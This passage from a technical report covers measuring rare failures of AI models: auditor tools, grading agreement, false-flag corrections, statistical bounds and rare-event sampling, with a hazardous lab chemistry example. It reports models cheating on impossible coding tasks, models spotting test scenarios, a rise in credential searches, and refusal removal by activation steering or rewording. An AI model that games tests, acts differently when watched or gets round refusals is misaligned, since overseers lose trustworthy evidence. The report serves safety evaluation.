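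The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the few large disagreements involved highly technical or jargon-heavy transcripts, so the judge may be less reliable on specialist work.

This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency once someone has described it, but much weaker evidence that it would find the chemist's problem. Each comparison used 50 transcripts per model, and a failure that happens one time in 50 has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of them.

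An independent test of Petri gives more reason for caution. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested the same models while changing only the material they gave the auditor. They measured three behaviours, including cheating on impossible coding tasks, which was scored from 1 to 10. In one case, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving it transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the auditor received only a summary of the benchmark. They found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

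More realistic scenarios don't fully solve the problem. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real prompts, tools and code. A judge then mistook the generated session for the real one in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. For a high-stakes scenario about shutting a model down, the share reached only 19.3%, even after they rewrote the seed. A dangerous laboratory request may also look like a test, however carefully someone writes it.

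Anthropic says Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour. An evaluator therefore can't predict the number of failures each month by multiplying a score from generated scenarios by the number of monthly sessions.

### What a good test case contains

A test case needs more than a prompt. The writer should also decide what a safe answer looks like before any model responds, because a fluent answer can make a grader more lenient. The chemist's task might produce this case:

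| Part | Laboratory example |
|---|---|
| Setting | A graduate student needs to move 20 ml of a liquid that ignites in air from the supplier's bottle to a flask. She has handled similar liquids under supervision. |
| Information withheld | Whether she has a supply of inert gas, and whether anyone experienced will be with her. |
| Safe action | Ask about both before giving the steps, or make the steps conditional on them. Explain how to keep air out throughout the transfer and how to prepare for a leak. |
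| Acceptable alternatives | Use a suitable syringe or a double-ended needle, or suggest a less reactive compound. |
| Point of referral | If she has no inert gas or would be working alone, tell her not to start and to speak to an experienced colleague or the laboratory's safety officer. |

Withholding this information at first lets the tester check whether the model refers the user to the safety officer only when it should. If the model asks about the gas and supervision, the tester gives one of two prepared replies, saying that the user has both or that she has neither. A model that always refers her to the safety officer will pass only when she has neither, and a model that always gives the steps will pass only when she has both.

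The list of alternatives keeps a grader from failing a safe method just because the case writer would have used a different one. To check the list, a second chemist can answer the case without seeing the list. If that answer would fail, the case is probably ambiguous or the grading instructions are wrong.

The writer must also say which faults count as serious. Leaving out the inert gas is serious, but forgetting to mention a label for the waste bottle probably isn't. Yu and colleagues found that only 14 of the 36 safety benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity have a principled justification for the levels. They point to established scales in other fields, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine.

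### How well graders agree

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading when failures are rare. Two graders who each flag one output in 100 at random will agree on 98% of outputs. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also works for more than two graders.

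Even specialists often disagree about how to grade an answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded the same answers. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, but the mean kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. In a larger set, 2,770 answers had no settled grade at first. One more physician's rating settled all but 233 of them.

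Some model graders now grade about as well as physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a model grader and the majority of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.81 when compared with their colleagues. The physicians did better in only one of six stages, detecting critical errors, which is the stage that matters most for safety. They scored 0.930 to the model's 0.906 on a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight, though that gap could be due to chance.

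*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports less encouraging results. On the same measure, GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 against one group of physicians and 0.74 against another, over 82,500 grading decisions. Difficult cases often involved plausible answers that omitted details such as a limit on a medication or when to seek emergency care.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which studied clinical notes written by AI, found that model graders are particularly bad at noticing missing information. In the chemist's task, an answer may be dangerous because it leaves out one step, even if every sentence in it is correct. A checklist should help, since "Does the answer say to keep the flask under inert gas?" is easier to grade than "Is this answer safe?"

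Written instructions also seem to help graders agree on severity. In the same study, two generations of one model family graded the severity of 171 errors without a written scale and had a kappa of 0.18. Two graders from different families who used a written scale reached 0.66. The pairs were different, so the scale may not explain the whole improvement. When the second pair disagreed, the benchmark used the lower severity. A safety evaluator should usually send such cases to an expert, because choosing the lower grade could hide a serious failure.

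*AURA-Eval* (2026) compared how people and five model graders judged the safety of AI agents' actions. Agreement among the people had an alpha of 0.76, and the models' most common verdict matched theirs in 66 of 84 cases. Across everything the study graded, the match rose to 97.7% when all five models agreed. Unanimous verdicts may need fewer expert checks, though the models could still share a mistake about unusual chemistry.

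When a model agrees with specialists as well as they agree with each other, this may be because the specialists disagree more. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and models wrote grading instructions and used them to rank the same outputs. In the first four experiments, clinicians agreed with one another better than with the models, and the median rank correlations between clinicians were 0.47 to 0.57. In the last three, the models agreed with clinicians as well as clinicians agreed with one another, but the correlations between clinicians had fallen to 0.38 to 0.43.

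Two chemists should grade the high-stakes answers independently, and a third should review their disagreements. If the chemists agree that three of 150 answers are failures and can't settle another three, the evaluator should report a failure rate between 2% and 4%.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose that 0.1% of outputs are serious failures, as in the specialised stratum of the worked deployment, and that a grader catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other outputs. In 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 safe outputs. Of its 1,089 flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%. The apparent failure rate is 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate.

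This grader is right about 99% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a grader for rare failures.

The same grader gives very different results elsewhere in the deployment:

| Tasks | True failure rate | Real flags per 100,000 outputs | False flags per 100,000 outputs | Share of flags that are real | Apparent failure rate |
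|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.001% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| Specialised | 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 1.09% |
| High-stakes rare | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% | 1.89% |
| The chemist's task | 2% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% | 2.78% |

Rohlfs and colleagues had this problem with real products. Over six months, their graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The team then chose a suitable model for each kind of failure and rewrote many of the instructions to ignore unclear or minor faults. Many graders also had to judge a case up to five times and flag it only if it failed every time. On 2,482 invented cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were real rose from 0.6% to 49%.

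Those figures probably make the new graders look better than they are, since the team used the same cases to choose its settings. The graders also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate set, but the team had deliberately made those failures obvious. Telling a grader to pass anything unclear would be risky for the chemist's task, where the whole failure may be one missing instruction.

Requiring several failing verdicts also means missing more failures. If each run made independent mistakes, requiring three failing verdicts would wrongly flag only one safe output in a million, but it would catch 73% of failures instead of 90%. Runs of the same model tend to repeat their mistakes, so in practice both false flags and catches will fall by less.

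### Correcting for a grader's errors

If the evaluator knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, there is a standard correction. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the share of failures the grader catches and $f$ the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags. The apparent failure rate $p$ combines real and false flags:

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

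$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. In the example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is correct.

The correction is exact when $r$ and $f$ are known, but an evaluator has to estimate them from outputs that experts have also graded. When failures are rare, a small error in $f$ can cause a large relative error in the corrected failure rate. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs but the evaluator estimates 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the evaluator estimates 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative.

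The formula for the variance shows how much expert grading would be needed. With $n$ outputs graded by the machine, and $m_0$ safe outputs and $m_1$ failures graded by experts as well, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}$$

Grading more outputs by machine shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on how many safe outputs the experts have graded. To reduce the standard error to half the true failure rate, experts would have to grade about 50,000 safe outputs. If they ignored the machine and graded a random sample themselves, about 4,000 outputs would be enough.

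In this example, the correction beats expert grading alone only if the grader wrongly flags fewer than about one in 1,400 safe outputs. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on comparisons of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though one succeeded on an easier benchmark.

A grader that can barely tell failures from safe outputs is also a problem, because the formula divides by the square of $r-f$, which is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that $r-f$ also varies with the model being graded. On biology questions, one grader had a difference of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can make the worse one look better, so an evaluator comparing a new model with an old one should measure the grader's errors on each.

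The outputs used to measure those errors should come from the same kind of sample as the main test. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, follow this rule at Pinterest because riskier material may be harder to grade. They use the correction when the share of wrongly flagged items reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, that share is more than nine-tenths of the measured rate, so the uncorrected rate would be useless.

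The evaluator should also measure the errors again whenever the grader changes. When a vendor upgraded one of the models that Rohlfs and colleagues used, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products hadn't become less accurate.

### Using a small expert sample

A small sample of expert-graded outputs is far more useful if the evaluator uses the machine's flags to choose it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes a similar method that groups outputs by a model's stated confidence. The method works even if that confidence is unreliable, as long as experts grade a random sample from each group and the evaluator weights the results by group size.

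Suppose experts grade 500 of the 1,089 flagged outputs and 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged ones. They will find about 41 failures among the flagged outputs, so the estimated total for that group is 1,089 × 41/500, or about 89. If they find none among the unflagged outputs, the estimated failure rate for all 100,000 outputs is 0.089%, close to the true 0.1%.

This design has a standard error of about 33% of the true rate, compared with 82% if the experts grade 1,500 randomly chosen outputs. That random sample would contain one or two failures on average, with a 22% chance of containing none.

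Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the failure rate calculated from the machine's grades and adjusts it by the average difference between expert and machine grades in a random sample. A newer version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight to give the machine's grades. In this example, even the best weight would reduce the variance by only about 7% compared with expert grading alone, while using the machine's flags to choose outputs for expert grading reduces it by more than 80%.

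As with screening sessions, the main weakness is the failures the machine misses. The random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs has only about a 10% chance of including one of the ten missed failures. If it does, that failure counts as 99 and roughly doubles the estimated rate. An evaluator who also searches the unflagged outputs for failures should keep the random sample separate so the search doesn't bias the estimate.

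For the chemist's task, the evaluator can skip these corrections and have specialists grade all 150 answers. The sample should contain about three failures, so missing one would lower the measured failure rate by a third.

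## Estimating failure rates when few or no failures are seen

Suppose specialists grade 150 answers to the chemist's question and find no serious failures. The true failure rate is still almost certainly above zero, but the evaluator can calculate an upper bound, which is the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. For 150 tests, that bound is about one in 50, which is also the model's true rate in the worked deployment.

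### What a clean result allows

If a model fails a fraction $p$ of the time, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 150 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/150, or 2%. Chemists ask the question 100 times a month, so the clean result still allows up to two serious failures a month. Lowering the bound to one failure a year, or one in every 1,200 times the question is asked, would take about 3,600 clean tests.

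The same reasoning applies to any group of tasks. Limiting failures to one a year always takes about three years' worth of sessions, all of them clean:

| Where at most one serious failure a year is allowed | Sessions a year | Clean tests needed | Grading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemist's task | 1,200 | 3,600 | 600 hours |
| All high-stakes rare tasks | 120,000 | 360,000 | 60,000 hours |
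| All specialised tasks | 5.9 million | 17.6 million | 2.9 million hours |
| All sessions | 120 million | 360 million | 60 million hours |

The bound means that if the true rate were above 2%, fewer than 5% of test sets this size would have no failures. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 2%. The difference matters when an evaluator tests many tasks, because some will pass by luck. If each of the 100 high-stakes tasks failed one time in 100, about 22 of them would pass 150 tests without a failure. Declaring those 22 safe and the others dangerous would be a mistake, because all 100 have the same failure rate.

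When a few tests fail, the bound has the same form with a larger number on top:

| Serious failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bound with 150 tests | Tests needed for a bound of one in 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2% | 3,600 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 3% | 5,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 4% | 7,600 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 5% | 9,300 |

If the evaluator saw three failures, the number expected at the chemist's true failure rate, they would estimate a rate of 2%, with an upper bound of about 5%.

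If a developer retrains a model after a failure, tests of the old version can't simply be added to tests of the new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that apparently the only way to become confident it hasn't is to run the repaired software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The evaluator of a language model also needs new test cases, because the developer may have trained on the old ones.

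The 3/n rule also depends on the tests being independent and resembling real use. Suppose the 150 tests are 30 scenarios with five wordings each, and the five versions always pass or fail together. The evaluator then has only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 2%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with a model in which a failure can change the chance that the next test fails. Even with 150 independent tests, the bound rises from 2% to 2.2% if graders catch only 90% of failures.

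### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian calculation answers a more natural question, which is how likely the model is to fail from now on. It requires a prior, which is a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before testing. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the chance that the next $m$ sessions all pass after $n$ clean tests is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 150 clean tests, the chance of getting through the next month's 100 sessions without a serious failure is 151/251, or 60%, and the chance of getting through a year is 11%. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for software that runs continuously. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing.

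The 95% upper bound under this prior is almost the same as 3/n, but a more confident prior can change it greatly. If the evaluator starts with a prior as strong as 3,450 clean tests would justify, the bound is about one in 1,150 before any testing. Another 150 real clean tests lower it to one in 1,200, the level for one failure a year, so the tests contribute very little.

A simpler prior shows the problem from the other side. Suppose the evaluator thinks the task is either dangerous, with a failure rate of one in 50, or fairly safe, with a rate of one in 10,000. If $\pi$ is the probability of "dangerous" before testing, Bayes' rule gives the probability after $n$ clean tests:

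$$\frac{\pi(0.98)^n}{\pi(0.98)^n + (1-\pi)(0.9999)^n}$$

| Probability of "dangerous" before testing | After 150 clean tests | After 300 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 31% | 2% |

Two evaluators with the same 150 results could therefore reasonably disagree by a factor of about 60. Another 150 tests would greatly reduce both probabilities, but not the ratio between them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, choosing a prior for convenience can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning". An evaluator who reports a Bayesian result should give the prior, the reason for choosing it and the result under at least one less favourable prior.

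### Pooling similar tasks

Pooling means combining test results from several tasks to estimate one failure rate. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests on each of the 100 high-stakes tasks and all 1,000 pass. The upper bound on the pooled failure rate is 0.3%, much lower than the bound that ten passes would give for a single task.

That bound applies only to the average failure rate across tasks. If the model failed one task one time in 50 and never failed the others, it would have an 82% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, even though its failure rate on that task would be almost seven times the pooled bound. Ten passes on that task alone would only support an upper bound of 26%.

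Pooling results across tasks can hide a task with a high failure rate, even when there are many failures. In the invented group of laboratory tasks used earlier to check predictions, the pooled failure rate is 1%, with an upper bound of 1.4%, but the failure rate for destroying leftover sodium is 3%.

Partial pooling is a compromise between using only a task's own results and using only the group's average. If a task has $x$ failures in $n$ tests and the group's rate is $r$, the estimate is

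$$\frac{x + mr}{n + m}$$

$m$ is the number of tests that the group's evidence counts as. It should be large if tasks in the group have similar failure rates, and small if they differ. The observed failure rates on the five laboratory tasks differed far more than chance would explain, and a standard calculation from those differences gives an $m$ of about 90. In the electrical group, where chance could explain the differences, the same calculation would give no upper limit on $m$.

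Suppose the chemist's task has three failures in 150 tests. With $m$ at 90 and a group rate of 1%, partial pooling gives an estimate of 1.6%, not far below the true 2%. With $m$ at 1,000, the estimate would be 1.1%, which is little better than using the group's average. Partial pooling is most useful when a task has no failures. For 150 tests without a failure, it gives an estimate of 0.4% instead of an implausible zero.

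Similar-looking tasks often turn out to have different failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are, and the same is true of tasks for a language model. It may be wrong to pool even the tests of a single task. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studied mathematics problems with interchangeable details and found that a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. In one case that Angell and colleagues tested, rewording a harmful request raised a small model's estimated chance of complying from about one in 8 million to 28%. Pooling results across wordings or tasks can therefore hide the inputs most likely to cause failures.

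### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Several newer methods try to estimate how often rare failures happen without running enough tests to see many of them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of work on language models as being at an early stage. Results so far are promising but uneven.

A prompt that produces a dangerous answer one time in ten and another that does so one time in a million will probably both pass a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to that prompt shows the dangerous behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test set to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

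The forecast converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. In a set of $n$ prompts, the riskiest one should be at about the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving gives its score:

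$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 1,000. The values of $-\ln p$ at those two points are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about one in 50, much higher than for any prompt in the test set.

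Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from as few as 100. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are usually the more dangerous error, and they made up 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

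Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50. Larger test sets helped a lot, reducing the error from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a chosen danger level were better, off by a factor of six or seven on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling answers. This is a poor measure of how likely an answer is to be dangerous in any way. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of about 1.5, but these elicitation probabilities had to be high enough for the keyword to show up in a few hundred answers.

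For the chemist's task, the worst prompt is less important than the total risk. If session $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and the model answers once in each of $n$ sessions, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This total can be high even if every $p_i$ is low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of it were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The method also takes a lot of time when a specialist must grade the answers. Sampling 100 answers to each of 150 prompts would give a chemist 15,000 answers to grade, which would take 2,500 hours. An evaluator with that much grading time would learn more from one answer to each of 15,000 different prompts, if that many realistic prompts existed. The method is better suited to behaviours that a program can recognise and that users trigger thousands of times a month.

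### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues developed a method for estimating the elicitation probability of a single prompt. They build a version of the model that is more likely to fail, sample answers from it, and use importance weights to correct for the change. Each failure $x$ counts as $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer and $q(x)$ is the altered model's. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled.

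Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are failures, and the original model is on average 1/2,000 as likely to give those failing answers. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 answers to see one failure.

Angell and colleagues built the altered model with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. They compared those signals on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusal, and partly removed it. If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers get enormous weights. To limit this, they blended the two models' word choices or let the altered model write only the beginning of an answer.

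On five small open models, the estimates generally matched direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The experiments also showed that testing only one answer per request can be very misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave their single most likely answers, each complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama had complied at least once with 74% of them and Qwen with 64%.

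The direct estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 samples per prompt, so they are imprecise for rare failures. At a true rate of one in 1,000, the samples would typically contain about ten failures, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. Some of the published estimates are below one in a billion, and nobody has checked those by direct sampling.

Only someone with access to the model's weights can use this method, which rules out most outside evaluators of commercial models. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. Removing a tendency to refuse makes harmful compliance more common, but the chemist's problem is an honest mistake about equipment. If the altered model never recommends the wrong needle, the estimate will probably be zero no matter how often the original does. The approach isn't limited to refusals, since Angell and colleagues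 got good results for invented facts and flattery, using 20 prompts for each. They haven't tested it on agents or on models that reason at length.

Newer work tries to avoid building an altered model by sampling only from the original. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically pause unfinished answers, use the model's internal signals to judge which seem likely to end in the failure, and devote more of the sampling to those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, but the method still requires access to the internal signals.

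Other researchers apply importance sampling to prompts instead of answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. This was precise enough to show that the failure rates of models with over 99.9% accuracy differed by up to 2.4 times. For rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that searching over prompts often finds no failures, so the estimate is zero. An evaluator could easily mistake this for a good result.

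### Reaching severe events in stages

RARETRAP, the method Eshra and colleagues used to estimate how often models write extremely long answers, divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the previous one does, then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Each stage creates new prompts by varying the worst tenth of the prompts from the previous stage, so a probability of one in 10,000 can be estimated as the product of four probabilities of about one in ten, each of which is easy to measure. The product is accurate only if the new prompts in each stage are a fair sample of all prompts at least that severe. If the search stays too close to the prompts it started from, it can miss another group of prompts that leads to the same failure.

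Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 200 to 3,700 prompts per estimate. About one prompt in 3,000 produced an output of 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was set to reason at length, compared with about one in 76 from GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. In nearly all of the GPT-5.4 cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance and the user would have received nothing.

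Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. The average of the five runs was always within the 95% interval from direct sampling. This is good evidence that the method is accurate for probabilities in the range they compared, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. The method needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

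The starting prompts were very different from ordinary requests. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Someone evaluating the chemist's task would have to replace them with realistic questions.

### The prompts behind the estimate

The three methods differ in what they need and what their authors have checked:

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Accuracy reported |
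|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts, Jones and colleagues | The worst prompt or total risk in a larger set | Many answers per prompt, or the probabilities of chosen words | Worst prompt within a factor of ten 72% of the time |
| Sampling from an altered model, Angell and colleagues | The failure rate of one prompt | Model weights | Similar to direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
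| Reaching events in stages, Eshra and colleagues | The share of prompts that lead to a severe response | Prompts and responses | Consistent with direct sampling in four comparisons |

All of these methods need a stated distribution of prompts, meaning a list or procedure that determines which prompts count and how often each occurs. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and didn't study what happens when users' requests change. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts quite well, but they had randomly split rewordings of the same requests between the seen and unseen prompts. Predicting the risk of a new kind of request would be much harder.

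A rare task that is missing from the distribution contributes nothing to the estimate, even if the model fails at it half the time. Better sampling from that distribution can't correct this. A forecast for the high-stakes stratum should therefore state which tasks it covers and give the estimated missing mass.

### The case against relying on tests alone

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure would be about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

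Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict how a program's reliability improves as programmers remove its bugs. For one program, a model predicted that it would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini likewise explain that frequent bugs show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and each fix improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

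*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the argument to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the 3/n rule with miles in place of tests, testers would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car was at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

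Estimating a failure rate takes much longer than putting an upper bound on it. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ failures. For that many deaths to occur, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. The chemist's task would need 4,800 tests.

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether evidence other than testing, including a good record with similar products, mathematical proofs and reliability figures for a system's parts, could support claims of extremely low failure rates for complex software. They concluded that combining such evidence with testing helps, but not enough to justify those claims. A proof, for instance, applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world.

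### Replies, and where they apply

The argument is strongest for systems that run constantly, and many rare tasks don't. Butler and Finelli give an approximate formula for the expected testing time:

$$D \approx \frac{RKt}{P}$$

Here $R$ is the time per test, $K$ is how often the system receives an input, $t$ is the length of the mission and $P$ is the allowed probability of failure. With ten inputs a second and a tenth of a second per test, testing in the flight-control example takes more than a million years. With one input a month and the same time per test, it takes 16 days.

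The chemist's question, at 100 sessions a month, is much closer to the slow system. A bound of one failure a year is therefore feasible for this task, though not for the whole deployment. The obstacle is the time each test takes. A specialist needs 600 hours for 3,600 tests, which would take six minutes at a tenth of a second each. Butler and Finelli similarly warned that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

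Real use provides far more evidence than a test fleet, but that evidence would arrive after the harm that a release decision is supposed to prevent. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* correctly calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, instead of the 400 years a test fleet would need. At the human death rate, those miles would include about 96 deaths. The software would probably also have changed many times over those 14 years.

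Conservative Bayesian inference addresses the shortage of tests more directly. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the evaluator specifies only the part of the prior that evidence can support, then uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the least favourable result.

For example, suppose the evaluator will say only that there is a probability $\phi$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The aim is to show that the rate is at most $p^*$, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly $\varepsilon$ or just above $p^*$, because those are the values that make clean tests least reassuring. After $n$ clean tests, the evaluator's confidence in the claim is then at least

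$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\phi)(1-p^*)^n}$$

For the chemist's task, let $p^*$ be one in 1,200 and $\varepsilon$ be one in 10,000. The number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on $\phi$:

| Prior probability that the rate is at most one in 10,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 4,000 |
| 80% | About 2,100 |
| 90% | About 1,000 |
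| 95% | None |

With a prior of 50%, the evaluator needs more than the 3,600 tests given by the simple rule. With a prior of 90%, the number falls by almost three-quarters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. The danger, shown in the last row, is that an evaluator who is already 95% sure doesn't need to test anything.

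The method guards against careless assumptions about the shape of the prior, but not against an unjustified value of $\phi$. A good record on similar tasks could justify the value. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, someone who began with no knowledge should give the next attempt a probability of success of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By this formula, a $\phi$ of 90% requires eight similar laboratory tasks, all with failure rates of at most one in 10,000. Showing this by testing would take about 30,000 tests without a failure for each task, or 240,000 in total, and would save 2,600 tests of the chemist's task. This makes sense only if the results already exist or will support claims about many other tasks.

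Conservative methods originally covered only tests without failures, but researchers have extended them to systems that do fail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further work that applies evidence from before a software change to the new version, if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is hard to justify for every rare task a general model performs. In OpenAI's coding replays, GPT-6 Astra's overall improvement hid a rise in searches for credentials. A similar overall improvement would be weak grounds for counting the old version's failure-free tests on the chemist's question toward the new version's record.

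## Adding up the risk, deciding what to allow and watching after release

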